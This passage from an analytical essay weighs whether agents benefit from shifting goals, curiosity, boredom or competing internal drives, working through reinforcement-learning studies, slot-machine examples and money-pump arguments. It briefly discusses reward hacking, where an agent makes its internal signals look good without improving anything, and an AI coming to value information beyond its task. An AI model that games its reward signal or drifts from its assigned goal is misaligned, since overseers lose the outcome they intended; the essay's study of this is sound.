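However, to choose the waltz for its pull, the pianist must predict that her own estimate of its value is too low. If she knew that the waltz was worth 10, her estimate would already be 10. She might have learned that unfamiliar waltzes usually turn out better than she expects, but if she used this knowledge fully, she would raise her estimate at once and lose the pull. The scheme seems to need an estimate that lags behind what the agent could work out. Gershman acknowledges that the scheme is not yet a practical algorithm, and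 reports no experiments with agents that use it.

Gershman's evidence comes from people and animals. In one study, most four- and five-year-olds took a pencil within easy reach when an adult told them to fetch one. When the adult suggested playing a game to get the pencil, they tended to jump for one higher up. In another study, children walked straight to a box of stickers when told to collect them, but mostly followed a spiral on the floor when told to play. They chose an inefficient goal and pursued it efficiently. Gershman calls this conditional rationality, and suggests that the children chose goals that would teach them something about their abilities. The fun of jumping would also explain the behaviour.

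Gershman also applies the theory to pigeons that gave up half their food for a signal showing whether food was coming, much like the starlings that preferred useless information. If the birds underestimate an option's value, they should seek news about it because the news will on average be better than they expect, while people who overestimate their looks or health should avoid news that will on average be worse. Both behaviors occur, but the theory is hard to refute unless someone measures the estimates separately, because it can explain seeking by pessimism and avoidance by optimism.

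### One fixed problem over a larger state

Gershman remarks that any scheme of this kind can be rewritten as a single "flat" problem with one fixed reward by including the agent's current goal and its estimates in the state. The pianist's state then includes where her hands are, which piece she is practising, and how much she expects from each piece. Her reward is always prediction error, and choosing a new piece is one of her actions.

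The two versions require very different amounts of computation. Suppose a task has 1,000 states and the agent has five possible goals, with ten possible estimates for each. Once it has chosen a goal, it can plan over 1,000 states. The flat problem also includes the current goal and all five estimates in each state, so it has 1,000 × 5 × 10⁵, or 500 million, states. Like the forager's running tally of past rewards, choosing one goal at a time lets an agent serve a fixed standard without evaluating everything at once.

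If a single fixed reward is enough for consistency, then Gershman's agent is consistent, but so is an agent that picks a new goal every hour by tossing a coin, as long as we include the coin in the state and reward the agent for obeying it. As with redescribing the options in a choice, describing changing goals as the pursuit of one fixed reward explains nothing by itself. To explain the changes, the higher-order objective has to let us predict which goals the agent will take up and drop. Gershman's objective does this, since it implies that the pianist will abandon the waltz when her estimate is right and not before.

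A better test is whether the agent protects its future goals. Suppose the pianist could sell the score of the study to pay for a lesson on the waltz. If she plans for her whole future, she will keep the score when the study would bring her more surprise than the lesson. If she plans only for the waltz, she will sell it and regret this when her goal changes. Gershman's flat agent would plan in the first way, but his two-level agent may plan in the second, because it optimises only for its current goal. The shortcut that saves so much computation can therefore make the agent undermine its later goals, even though one fixed rule selects them all.

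Whether the waltz is a terminal goal depends on the same distinction. If someone would gladly swap it for any equally surprising piece, the waltz is a means to surprise. If she has fixed on it and no longer considers why she chose it, she is pursuing it for its own sake, at least for now. Gershman contrasts choosing a goal with ordinary choices, such as which patch to forage in, where the reward stays the same. Having a baby is an example of choosing a goal, and it can radically change what a person finds rewarding. A parent who comes to love the child would not swap the child for an equally surprising alternative, so a goal first chosen to serve a higher-order objective may stop depending on it.

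An agent can also acquire lasting preferences from its own history. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that moved around a simulated frozen lake with no reward for any square. After each episode, their preference for the kinds of state they had been in grew stronger, while a separate part of their objective favoured gaining information. The agents developed firm preferences and kept to a small area when the lake stayed the same, but they remained unsure what they preferred and went on exploring when the researchers kept rearranging it.

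This comes closer to premise 2, that shifting motivation is inconsistency in goals, than a curious agent's task-switching does. Two of these agents could start with the same learning rule and end up wanting different things because they started in different places. Both would be equally consistent by the standard of the rule, but the rule alone does not determine their preferences, so predicting what such an agent would pursue also requires knowing its history. The instability also came from the surroundings, since the agents' preferences settled in a world that stayed the same.

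## Several competing drives in one agent

The worm-eating agent valued both food and novelty, but it added the two into one total before acting. A designer can instead keep rewards separate, so that one part of the agent learns to get food, another learns to get water, and a fixed rule resolves conflicts between them. This internal conflict seems wasteful compared with weighing everything at once, so we might expect evolution to have removed it.

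### Why a single purpose might need rival parts

Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, analysed decision-making systems mathematically and found that, under natural physiological limits, the best system for a single purpose can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another. This can happen even if natural selection acts only on the whole system.

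Separate drives can save memory. Suppose an animal has four needs, each at one of ten levels, and can choose among five actions. A table with the value of every action for every combination of needs has 10⁴ × 5, or 50,000, entries. Four separate tables, one for each need, have only 4 × 10 × 5, or 200, entries in total. If the benefits to the four needs add up, the animal can sum each action's values from the small tables and make exactly the same choices as it would with the large one.

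When this animal is hungry and thirsty, its food table favours the berry bush and its water table favours the stream. Each table accounts for only one need, so an animal that always followed the food table would die of thirst. The animal has both tables because together they keep it alive.

Livnat and Pippenger conclude that the best system *can* involve conflict, which is weaker than saying that every limited system needs it. Their conclusion also depends on how limited the system is. In the example, separate tables would not improve the choices of an animal with room for 50,000 entries.

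Separate parts may also protect an agent from damage by mutations, which accumulate over generations and are mostly harmful. *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures* (Bisin and Iantchev, 2010) compares two three-module designs. In the modular design, two modules each recommend an action, and the third carries out whichever is closer to its own estimate of the right action. In the unitary design, all three modules connect directly and produce one response together.

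Suppose two harmful mutations hit the first adviser and none hit the other modules. Both mutations affect behaviour in the unitary design, but neither does in the modular design, because the third module follows the undamaged adviser. Bisin and Iantchev proved that in a stable environment a population with the modular design grows faster in the long run than one with the unitary design, even if the modular design saves no energy.

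The advisers in this example disagree only because one is broken. The animal benefits from having a spare adviser, and the conflict is a by-product. Computers also copy software almost without error, so an AI system needs little protection from inherited mutations.

In Bisin and Iantchev's model, conflict is more useful when the environment fluctuates in ways the agents can't detect, because it makes members of the population behave differently from one another, so they don't all make the same mistake. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, and an animal leaves three offspring if it has prepared for the right weather and 0.2 on average if it hasn't. If every animal prepares for rain, a wet year and a dry year multiply the population by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and it eventually dies out. If half of each generation prepares for each kind of weather, the population grows by a factor of 1.6 every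 year.

But an individual animal can expect 1.6 offspring in a given year whichever weather it prepares for. The benefit goes to the lineage, so it is not a reason for a single agent to have competing drives. The unitary design also responds more precisely to changes in the environment, and Bisin and Iantchev's modular design is guaranteed to do better only if it is precise enough.

### One objective for many needs

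An agent with several needs doesn't have to have several parts. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, describe agents that keep internal variables, such as temperature and blood sugar, close to their best levels, or *set points*. The agent has a single *drive*, D, which measures how far its whole internal state is from the set points. One version is

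D = √(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + …)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the distances of the variables from their set points. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces D.

If water is the only need and the agent is four units short, D is 16. The first unit of water reduces D to 9, which gives a reward of 7, while the last unit gives a reward of only 1. A drink is therefore worth more when the agent is thirstier. This preference depends on the agent's state, but its objective never changes and it has no internal conflict.

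For a path that ends at the set points, the discounted rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start and γ is the discount factor. The agent can't change D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping the discounted total of its later drives as low as possible. In one simulation, an agent learned to shiver when it heard a bell that signalled a coming chill. Shivering pushed its temperature above the set point for a while, but kept it closer to the set point overall.

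### One network or four

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared a single agent of this kind with one made of separate parts. Both lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different corner, and had an internal variable for each resource. The variables started at 0.5 and had a set point of 5. Gathering a resource raised the matching variable, and every variable fell by 0.004 at each step. The agents started in the centre, could see only the nearest squares, and had a single life of 30,000 steps to learn.

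The first agent was a single neural network that learned from reductions in its overall drive. The modular agent had four smaller networks, each of which learned only from changes in its own variable. Every network saw all four variables and the same part of the grid. To choose a move, the modular agent added up the values its four networks gave each direction and took the direction with the highest total. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

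Dulberg and colleagues first varied how much the agents explored by moving at random. At one extreme, an agent began by moving at random and gradually reduced this to 1 per cent of its moves over 10,000 steps; at the other, it was down to 1 per cent almost from the start. The single network did better with more early exploration, but the modular agent did well at every level of exploration. Even with almost no random moves, it matched or beat the best single networks.

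In the second test, Dulberg and colleagues suddenly changed one variable to 20 halfway through the agents' lives and held it there. The networks had never encountered that value. Across 50 runs of each type, the single network lost control of the other three variables and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them stable.

The team's longer study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to various environments, including some that changed over time. The modular agents again explored without being explicitly instructed to, and they coped better with change. They also still maintained their variables well as the number of needs increased. The study attributed these advantages to the exploration and to more efficient representation, since a specialist network has less to learn.

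### Exploring on behalf of other drives

The proposed mechanism is that an agent exploring for one need is often exploiting what it knows about another. Palm and Schwenker (2019) had already suggested this in *Artificial Development by Reinforcement Learning Can Benefit From Multiple Motivations*. A thirsty agent walks to the water it knows about and may find food on the way. The worm-eating agent valued novelty, but no part of this agent has to. The water network takes the agent somewhere the food network would not have chosen, and the food network learns from the trip.

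However, a single network with four needs also walks to water when thirsty and can learn about the food it passes. The mechanism therefore better explains why several needs help an agent explore than why four networks should beat one. Dulberg and colleagues hypothesize that disagreement between modules also drives exploration.

The single network was also a limited baseline. Both agents used the discount factor that suited the single network best, but the single network explored only by making random moves. The 2022 experiments did not include a single network with a curiosity reward, which might have found the four corners just as well.

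Finding the corners is also most of the difficulty in this task. Once an agent knows where they are, it can walk round all four in about 40 steps, and each variable falls by only 0.16 in that time. An agent that explores well should therefore do well here, even if it is no better than other agents at harder decisions about dividing its time.

### A difference in the rewards

The result of the second test may have more to do with the reward formula than with having four networks. The single network's reward came from the formula for D with all four variables. Each module used the same formula with only its own variable, which reduces to x². The modules' drives therefore add up to x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄², which differs from the single network's drive.

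Suppose an agent is one unit short of water and drinks that unit. The table gives its reward when one other variable is also away from its set point.

| Distance of the other variable from its set point | Reward to the single network | Reward to the water module |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 15 | **0.002** | 1.00 |

The bottom row corresponds to the test, because a variable fixed at 20 is 15 units above its set point. By this formula, the change cut the single network's reward for a drink by a factor of about 450 but did not affect the water module's reward. The single network then gained very little reward from meeting its other needs, so it is not surprising that it neglected them.

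Yoshida and colleagues count this competition between needs as a strength of the formula, because animals show it too. A starving animal should put off drinking if it is only slightly thirsty. But the formula works badly when one need is extreme and the agent can do nothing about it.

A fairer baseline would be a single network trained on the sum of the modules' rewards. If it also stayed stable after the change, the formula would explain the result, but if it lost control, the use of four separate networks would explain it. Dulberg and colleagues (2022) did not report this comparison.

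The exploration result is less open to this objection. At the start of an agent's life, all four variables are equally far from their set points, and the single network receives half the reward that the matching module does for a small improvement in any of them. That difference might affect how fast the network learns, but it creates no incentive to neglect any one need.

### Many goals as protection against a flawed measure

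A single goal can also be harmful if it measures the wrong thing. In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) describe an animal's goals, such as food and mates, as *proxies*, or imperfect stand-ins, for fitness. They argue that an animal serves its fitness better by balancing these goals than by pursuing one to excess. They point out that the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, has separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating. In their view, addiction occurs when the whole system gets stuck on one goal.

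Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argue from examples and did not test the idea in an experiment. An invented case shows when the idea would work. An animal rates possible foods by taste, by how full it feels, and by how well it feels an hour later.

| Option | Taste | Fullness | An hour later | Sum | Sum with each score capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary food | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | **18** |
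| Sweetened junk | 10 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| Drug | 30 | 2 | 1 | **33** | 13 |

An animal that judged only by taste would choose the junk over the food. Adding the three scores corrects this mistake but doesn't protect the animal from the drug, because one extreme score outweighs the other two. So protection depends on how the animal combines its goals, as well as on having several.

The animal could choose by majority vote across the three measures. Ordinary food would then beat both the junk and the drug by two votes to one, but voting can also produce circular preferences, as it did with Ruth's rankings of cake, fruit and soup. The animal doesn't have to accept this inconsistency to protect itself, because capping each score at 10 and then adding also puts ordinary food first. This method gives every option a fixed score, so it can never produce circular preferences.

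Neither method protects an agent if all its measures are wrong in the same way. A food that tasted good, filled the stomach and left the animal feeling well for an hour would score highly on all three measures, even if it damaged the animal's arteries over 20 years.

The forum post *irrationality as a defense mechanism for reward hacking* proposes that being inconsistent about goals is a defence against reward hacking. An agent knows the world only through its internal signals, so it could make those signals look good without improving anything outside. If the agent is unsure what it wants, it has no single signal to manipulate.

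A follow-up, *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, describes two ways such an agent might act. It could pick one of its candidate preferences at random each time, or weigh them all by its confidence in each. Picking at random gives poor protection in the example, because an animal that chose among the three measures this way would take the drug a third of the time. Weighing them can work better, especially with a cap, but the agent's choices are then consistent as long as its confidence in each preference stays the same. The protection in this case comes from the agent's uncertainty about its goal rather than from inconsistent goals.

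### Conflict inside, consistency outside

Conflicting parts can produce a definite result. Spurrett's *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?* discusses genes whose activity depends on which parent they came from. The father's genes gain more if the embryo takes more from its mother, because she may later have young by other males. In mice, a gene active when it comes from the father makes the embryo grow, and one active when it comes from the mother breaks down the growth factor that the first gene produces. The two effects largely cancel out, and the embryo ends up a particular size.

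Some biologists have suggested that similar conflicts between genes explain why people struggle to make decisions and stick to them. Spurrett replies that they confuse two kinds of consistency. A baby that cries more than is best for its genes as a whole is not serving a unified interest, but its crying may still be stable and predictable, and in that sense consistent.

The same distinction applies to motives whose strength varies. Palm and Schwenker give each motive an urgency, which rises with time and falls when the agent gets the matching reward. They conclude that motives have no fixed exchange rate and that the agent's values can't be reduced to a single value. But as with Ruth's lunch and her hour's work, a single rule can cover the changing exchange rate if the urgencies are part of the agent's state.

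*Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* gives the example of Bob, a vegan who also wants to be good to his family, who have cooked him a chicken for Christmas. If he eats it, his guilt may lead him to give money to an animal charity. Over the year he gives weight to both values, though someone who saw only the dinner would conclude that he had dropped his principles.

Dulberg and colleagues' modular agent is consistent in this sense too. Apart from occasional random moves, a trained agent always makes the same choice in the same state, because it adds up its four networks' values the same way. Its internal conflict is real, since different rewards drive the networks. But because its choices are consistent, the agent gives little support to premise 2, that shifting motivation is goal inconsistency.

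The agent would have a single goal, despite its four networks, if each network correctly predicted its own future rewards given what the whole agent was going to do. The four predictions would then add up to the agent's expected total reward, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

But each of these networks learns by the standard method, which assumes that the network will choose all the later moves itself. That assumption can cause serious errors. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left for food worth 10, go right for water worth 10, or wait. Once it goes one way, it can't come back for the other reward. The discount factor is 0.9.

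| Move | Value to the food network | Value to the water network | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Right | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 9 | 9 | **18** |

Each network gives waiting a value of 9 because it calculates that value as if it alone will choose the next move. The agent therefore waits, faces the same choice again, and never eats or drinks, so its behaviour is predictable but serves neither goal. Dulberg and colleagues' agents did not get stuck this way, perhaps because a trip to one corner never stopped them from visiting the others later. A single network trained on the summed reward would also avoid the problem, because it would learn that waiting only delays a reward of 10.

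## Can planning replace boredom and curiosity?

Curiosity multiplied the worm-eating agent's meals several hundredfold, but the agent it was compared with had no sensible way to explore. Premise 3, that no agent with a fixed goal gets the benefit of shifting motivation without unacceptable drawbacks, needs a harder test, against an agent that keeps one goal throughout and explores whenever exploring will further that goal.

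### Trying the unknown machine

Suppose an agent has ten plays on two slot machines and wants to win as much as possible. The first machine pays 1 with probability 0.6. The second pays 1 with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent thinks these are equally likely, so a single play on it is worth 0.5 on average. An agent that looked only at the next play would always choose the first machine and win an average of 6.0 in total.

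Now let the agent try the second machine once. If it wins, the chance that the machine is a good one rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so another play there is worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it loses, another play is worth only 0.18, and it should go back to the first machine. A win and a loss are equally likely, so an agent that then commits to the better machine averages

0.5 + 9 × (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 6.89

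The trial play gives up 0.1 and makes each later play worth 0.11 more. In Agrawal and colleagues' terms, Gain is 0.11 and Need is 9, so the information is worth 0.11 × 9 = 0.99.

| Plays left | Never try the second machine | Try it once, then commit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.60** | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.20 | **1.21** |
| 10 | 6.00 | **6.89** |
| 100 | 60.00 | **70.79** |

Trying the unknown machine is a mistake with one play left, because the agent can't use what it learns, but it becomes marginally worthwhile with two plays left.

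The agent can do even better if it keeps learning. If it stays with the second machine until its losses there outnumber its wins, it averages about 7.04 over ten plays, compared with 7.5 for an agent that knew from the start which kind of machine it was facing.

This agent places no value on novelty itself. It explores to win more, and it stops when exploring no longer helps. An agent with a built-in bonus of 0.2 for trying an unfamiliar machine also tries the second machine when ten plays remain, but it makes the same choice on the last play, because 0.5 plus the 0.2 bonus is still more than 0.6.

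### The Gittins index

With many machines, the agent seems to need a plan that covers every combination of results. In the 1970s the mathematician John Gittins showed that in some cases it can give each machine a score of its own and always play the one with the highest score. The score, now called the *Gittins index*, is the highest value the agent can get for

(expected discounted reward before stopping) / (expected discounted number of plays before stopping)

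by choosing when to stop playing that machine, after at least one play. It equals the sure payment per play that would make the agent indifferent between the payment and the machine.

A machine known to pay 0.6 has an index of 0.6. The index of the unknown machine depends on γ, the discount factor.

| Discount factor γ | Index of the unknown machine |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 |
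| 0.99 | 0.89 |

An agent that cares only about the next play values the unknown machine at its average of 0.5. The index rises further above that average the more the agent cares about the future, and the difference is the value of the chance to learn. When γ is 0.9, the index starts at 0.81. One win raises it to 0.89, while one loss lowers it to 0.46 and makes the agent switch to the first machine.

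If ten machines each have 100 possible states, there are 100¹⁰ joint states, but the agent needs to compute only 1,000 index values, one for each state of each machine.

However, the guarantee holds only under strict conditions. The agent must play one machine at a time, for an unlimited number of plays, and discount future rewards by the same factor at every step. Playing one machine must reveal nothing about the others, switching must take no time or effort, and a machine must not change while the agent plays another. Foragers don't meet the switching condition when they have to travel between patches. Agrawal and colleagues' agent doesn't meet the last condition, because the task it isn't doing keeps changing. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1999 that when unplayed machines can change, finding the best policy is, in general, at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with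 a moderate amount of memory. No fast method is known for problems this hard.

### Too many futures to calculate

In a richer environment, an agent has to plan for what it might learn as well as what it might do. If it has five actions and can make ten different observations after each, a single step can go 50 ways and 20 steps can go about 10³⁴ ways, which is too many for any computer to work through.

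This is the best case for built-in drives, because the worm-eating agent's novelty reward took only one division and one subtraction to calculate, and it replaced a plan that could have been far beyond the agent's abilities. Heylighen's objection that no physical computer could evaluate every outcome is correct here for exact planning.

But a fixed-goal agent can use shortcuts too. One is *posterior sampling*, in which the agent picks a possibility at random, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is, and acts as if it were true. In the slot-machine game, the agent starts with a 50% chance of assuming that the second machine is good and playing it. After one loss there, that chance falls to 10%. Over ten plays it averages about 6.75, most of the way from 6.0 to the best possible 7.04. It gets no reward for novelty, and its goal is always to win, even though its choices vary from run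 to run.

Planning is harder when an agent doesn't know what it might find. The slot-machine agent had a list of two possibilities and a probability for each, but an inventor has no such list and so can't calculate what an idea nobody has had would be worth. A novelty reward doesn't need a list, which gives it an advantage in open-ended work.

An agent can partly solve this problem by tracking how often exploring has been useful. Suppose an AI system designs batteries, and one untested idea in 20 has saved it 50 hours of later work. If testing an idea takes two hours, each test saves 2.5 hours on average, so testing is worthwhile even though the system can't predict which idea will succeed. If only one idea in 30 succeeds, each test saves about 1.7 hours on average and the system should stop, though a system driven by curiosity might carry on. However, this method depends on past experience,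 which a new system doesn't have.

### Would an AI without boredom get anything done?

Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *In Praise of Boredom* that human boredom is only one way to explore. On this view, boredom evolved because it made people explore, but people now want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake. They don't want novelty in everything. Nobody needs a new way to breathe, but playing the same video game level forever would be intolerable, even if the colours changed slightly each time.

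Yudkowsky contrasts people with a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would keep devoting some of its resources to looking for better methods and the rest to using the best one found so far, searching less as the improvements got smaller. The slot-machine agent behaves similarly, since it explores early, if at all, and then usually settles on one slot machine.

A paperclip maker could get the practical benefit of boredom without sharing the human dislike of repetition. That dislike may also be weaker in people than Yudkowsky supposes. One commenter on the post objected that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and want a new car or a promotion mainly for status.

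In *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, Taylor doubts that boredom is a good example of a human value, because it is instrumental to other values, and suggests that avoiding pain is a better one. A commenter replied that this confuses evolution's purposes with a person's own. Everything from friendship to fear of pain served reproduction, but people find boredom unpleasant in itself. The commenter compared boredom to fear of heights, which people don't acquire by working out that falling off a cliff would interfere with their plans. They would have the fear even if they grew up somewhere it was useless.

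Taylor answered that boredom also helps during a person's life, because it leads them to explore and find useful things to do. Taylor concluded that an AI that never got bored but otherwise resembled a human would be ineffective at open-ended work, and was not worried about such an AI taking over. The commenter, by contrast, thought that someone who wanted to make a humanlike AI as capable as possible would give it innate boredom in "childhood" and then let the boredom fade away completely. By then the AI would have learned strategies for managing its own thinking, which would serve the same purpose more flexibly.

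The two positions are closer than they seem. An AI that lost its boredom without a replacement would probably get stuck, as Taylor expects. But if boredom is useful because it leads people to better things to do, any other way of finding those things would also work. Taylor accepted that curiosity is more helpful early in life and that an AI could later learn it as an instrumental goal. The remaining dispute is over whether an agent can learn the replacement without having the drive first, and whether the drive can then fade without loss.

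Soares (2023), in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, distinguishes behaving as curious people do, having a drive that produces this behaviour, and valuing curiosity for its own sake. A capable AI probably has to notice surprises and study them until it understands them. It doesn't follow that the AI needs a humanlike drive to do this, or that it will value curiosity for its own sake. Soares makes the same argument about survival. An AI that has to fetch coffee doesn't need to fear death to reject a plan that involves walking in front of a truck. It can reject the plan because the coffee would go unfetched.

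In the best reply, a commenter agreed that a superintelligent system could plan its way to curious behaviour, but asked "how do you get there?" An agent that knows almost nothing can't work out that surprises are worth studying. The agent in the 100-step corridor had the same difficulty before it first reached the reward.

That is a good argument for giving a learning agent curiosity, but it supports premise 3 only in part. If designers can switch curiosity off once the agent has learned enough, the finished agent can have a fixed goal and still explore well. Human development offers a loose parallel. In Edge's *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik compares childhood to simulated annealing, a search method that starts by trying options widely, including poor ones, and gradually narrows to the best. The comparison makes it plausible that a capable mind needs less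 exploration as it matures, but leaves open whether adults explore less because they have learned better strategies or because their curiosity weakens with age.

There is also a risk that an agent comes to value information for its own sake. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* suggests that seeking information is so important to learning that it may have acquired its own value, through evolution or during development. If this can happen during development in people, an AI that learns to seek information for its task might come to want information whether or not it helps with the task. Its goals would then have changed, but as a side effect of learning to explore, not because it needed the change in order to explore.

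### Learning to explore from many tasks

Designers may be able to avoid a built-in drive even during training. Suppose they train an agent on thousands of slot-machine games, with different machines each time, and reward it only for its total winnings in each game. The agent can remember earlier plays within a game. In games like the one above, policies that try the unknown machine earn 6.89 on average, compared with 6.0 for policies that don't, so training favours exploration without any reward for novelty.

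In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks this way. On most of the slot-machine problems, the networks did about as well as methods people had designed, including the Gittins index. On the hardest problem, with 50 machines and 500 plays, they did noticeably worse than the index.

A comment on Soares's post argues that animals need drives because of limits that machines don't share. A kitten has to play because it can't inherit an adult cat's skill at hunting, whereas a robot cat could start with a copy of a trained network. Robots trained in simulations with changing conditions have learned to adjust to a real body within seconds. Robots could also learn as a group through a shared network, while each commits to one theory about the world until it succeeds or fails. In this form of posterior sampling, spread over many robots, the group would explore well even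 though each robot would look closed-minded.

The comment also points out that AI systems can learn from what people have already tried, including years of video of foolish stunts. That lets a system benefit from human curiosity without having any of its own. This helps less with problems nobody has explored, where open-ended exploration matters most.

Early language models explored poorly when they had only their general training to rely on. In *Can large language models explore in-context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) described slot-machine problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and let them choose. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned step by step and received a summary of its past results. All three models are now well out of date. Still, GPT-4's need for the summary shows that its difficulty was at least partly in using the unsummarized history,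 and a stronger liking for novelty might not have fixed that.

Training has since improved exploration. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (*LLMs are Greedy Agents*, 2025) found that small language models tended to settle too early on the best option they had seen. Reinforcement learning on the task made them explore more, and a bonus for trying new actions during training helped further. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (*Training a Generally Curious Agent*, 2025) trained models on various tasks that required gathering information, such as twenty questions. The models then did better on kinds of task they had not trained on.

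Both results suggest that a language model can learn when to explore without needing a permanent drive to explore. Schmied and colleagues' experiment supports the commenter under Taylor's post, because the bonus for novelty helped during training and the trained model didn't receive it afterwards. The experiment is weaker evidence about what the model wants, because training with that bonus might have led the model to value novelty itself.

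Training across many tasks also doesn't fully explain how an agent starts exploring. It works when some early attempts explore by luck and earn more reward. If every task were like the corridor that sends the agent back to the start, there would be no such successes to reinforce. A novelty reward, human demonstrations or a series of easier tasks could each solve this, so even then a drive is only one option.

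### What would show that a drive is necessary

To test premise 3, researchers would have to compare a curious agent with one that lacks curiosity but has the same experience and computing power, and can use them to plan, to sample possibilities at random or to learn about exploration from other tasks. Removing curiosity from an agent and finding that it does worse shows only that exploring is better than not exploring. Researchers would also have to score both agents on the outside goal, because a curious agent could visit more places or make better predictions without getting more of what its designers wanted.

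The choice of drive also matters, because if one drive failed to help, another still might. *Merits of Curiosity*, by Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, considers several, including novelty, surprise, information gain and empowerment, which is roughly an agent's control over what happens next.

Researchers should then repeat the comparison with more capable agents, and switch the drive off in some of them after training. If the agents with a permanent drive kept their lead as memory, planning and training increased, that would be strong evidence for premise 3. If the lead shrank, the drive would seem to compensate for limits in those areas. If agents needed the drive during training but did just as well without it afterwards, it would be a requirement of training rather than something capable agents have to keep.

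Sorg and colleagues' worm experiments, in which better planning removed the advantage of the novelty reward, come close to part of this test, as do Pîslar and colleagues' video-game experiments with exploration turned off. But the designers of these experiments had already decided what counted as food or points, so the agents never had to discover what kinds of things were worth looking for. A drive such as curiosity would be hardest to replace in scientific research or invention, where much of the work is discovering what to look for and an agent may have too little relevant experience to estimate the value of exploring.

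## The costs of inconsistency and the pressure to remove it

A capable agent that can explore well without a permanent drive might still keep its inconsistent goals if they did it no harm. Economists and philosophers have long argued that inconsistency is harmful. Their standard example is the money pump, which exploits circular preferences.

### A circle of trades

Suppose an agent owns item A and 100 coins. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it will pay 1 coin to swap any item for one it prefers. A trader makes it three offers.

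| Trade | Item the agent now owns | Coins left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | 100 |
| A for C | C | 99 |
| C for B | B | 98 |
| B for A | A | **97** |

The agent has its original item back and is 3 coins poorer. Its course of action was *dominated*, meaning that an available alternative (here, refusing every offer) was better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. If the trader carries on, the agent will have one coin left after 33 circles.

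The argument relies on several premises:

- The agent's preferences form a circle, and it will pay to act on each of them.
- It judges each offer separately, by comparing the two items in front of it.
- Its preferences stay the same throughout and don't depend on its earlier trades.
- It would rather have more coins than fewer.
- Someone makes the offers in the right order.

Circular preferences can arise from ordinary reasoning. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a job applicant who pays a dean $20 for each change of contract and, after three changes, is back with the original contract and $60 poorer. The applicant prefers contract A to contract B because A is more prestigious and its salary is only slightly lower. Suppose the salaries for A, B and C are $100,000, $105,000 and $110,000, and A is the most prestigious and C the least. An applicant who ignores differences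 of $5,000 but not of $10,000 will choose A over B and B over C for the prestige, but C over A for the money.

The premise that the agent judges each offer separately is easier to reject. An agent that sees the exploitation coming can refuse to trade, which Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* calls the foresight response. Suppose the agent knows all three offers in advance, and the trader leaves for good after any refusal. The agent would swap B for A at the last offer, so the second offer is a choice between keeping C with 99 coins and ending up with A and 97. It prefers C to A, so it refuses. The agent therefore accepts only the first offer, paying 1 coin for an item it prefers.

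A cleverer trader can exploit even this agent. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) uses problems in which an agent that reasons backwards from the end will want to stop at every step. For example, the trader might first offer to let the agent keep A and stop trading for 1 coin. If the agent refuses, it can take B for free and stop. If it refuses that too, it can choose A or C for free.

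At the last step, the agent would choose C. So one step earlier, it would be choosing between B and C, and would choose B. At the first step, it is therefore choosing between A with 99 coins and B with 100, so it pays the coin. It could have kept A and all its coins by refusing twice and then choosing A.

An agent that makes a plan and sticks to it avoids this loss. It decides at the start to refuse twice and take A, and does so even though it prefers C by then. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, accepts that nobody can exploit such a resolute chooser but denies that rationality requires resoluteness, because rationality applies to each action separately. However, the fact that resoluteness works matters more for predicting what capable agents will be like. A resolute agent can keep its circular preferences if it is willing to act against one of them.

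### Which kinds of inconsistency are exploitable

The money pump applies directly to circular choices, but much less to the other things people call inconsistency. A trader can't exploit someone just because she switches activities. Ruth, the office worker, dropped her quarterly report because a client's contract had become more useful for keeping her job, and she wouldn't pay to switch back to the report five minutes later.

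State-dependent preferences are exploitable only if the agent ignores its own future. Suppose a sandwich is worth 9 to Ruth when she is hungry and 2 after she has eaten. A colleague could buy tomorrow's sandwich from her for 3 after lunch and sell it back for 8 at noon the next day, leaving her 5 poorer. Ruth can prevent this by remembering that she will be hungry tomorrow, even though her preferences still change with her hunger.

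Internal conflict does no harm in trade if the parts of the agent reach consistent decisions, as Dulberg and colleagues' four networks did by adding up their values. A majority vote among the parts can produce circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which a trader could exploit. But some circular choices are safe, such as those of McNamara and colleagues' forager, which arise only because the foods on offer indicate what it will find next, so each choice still gets it the most energy.

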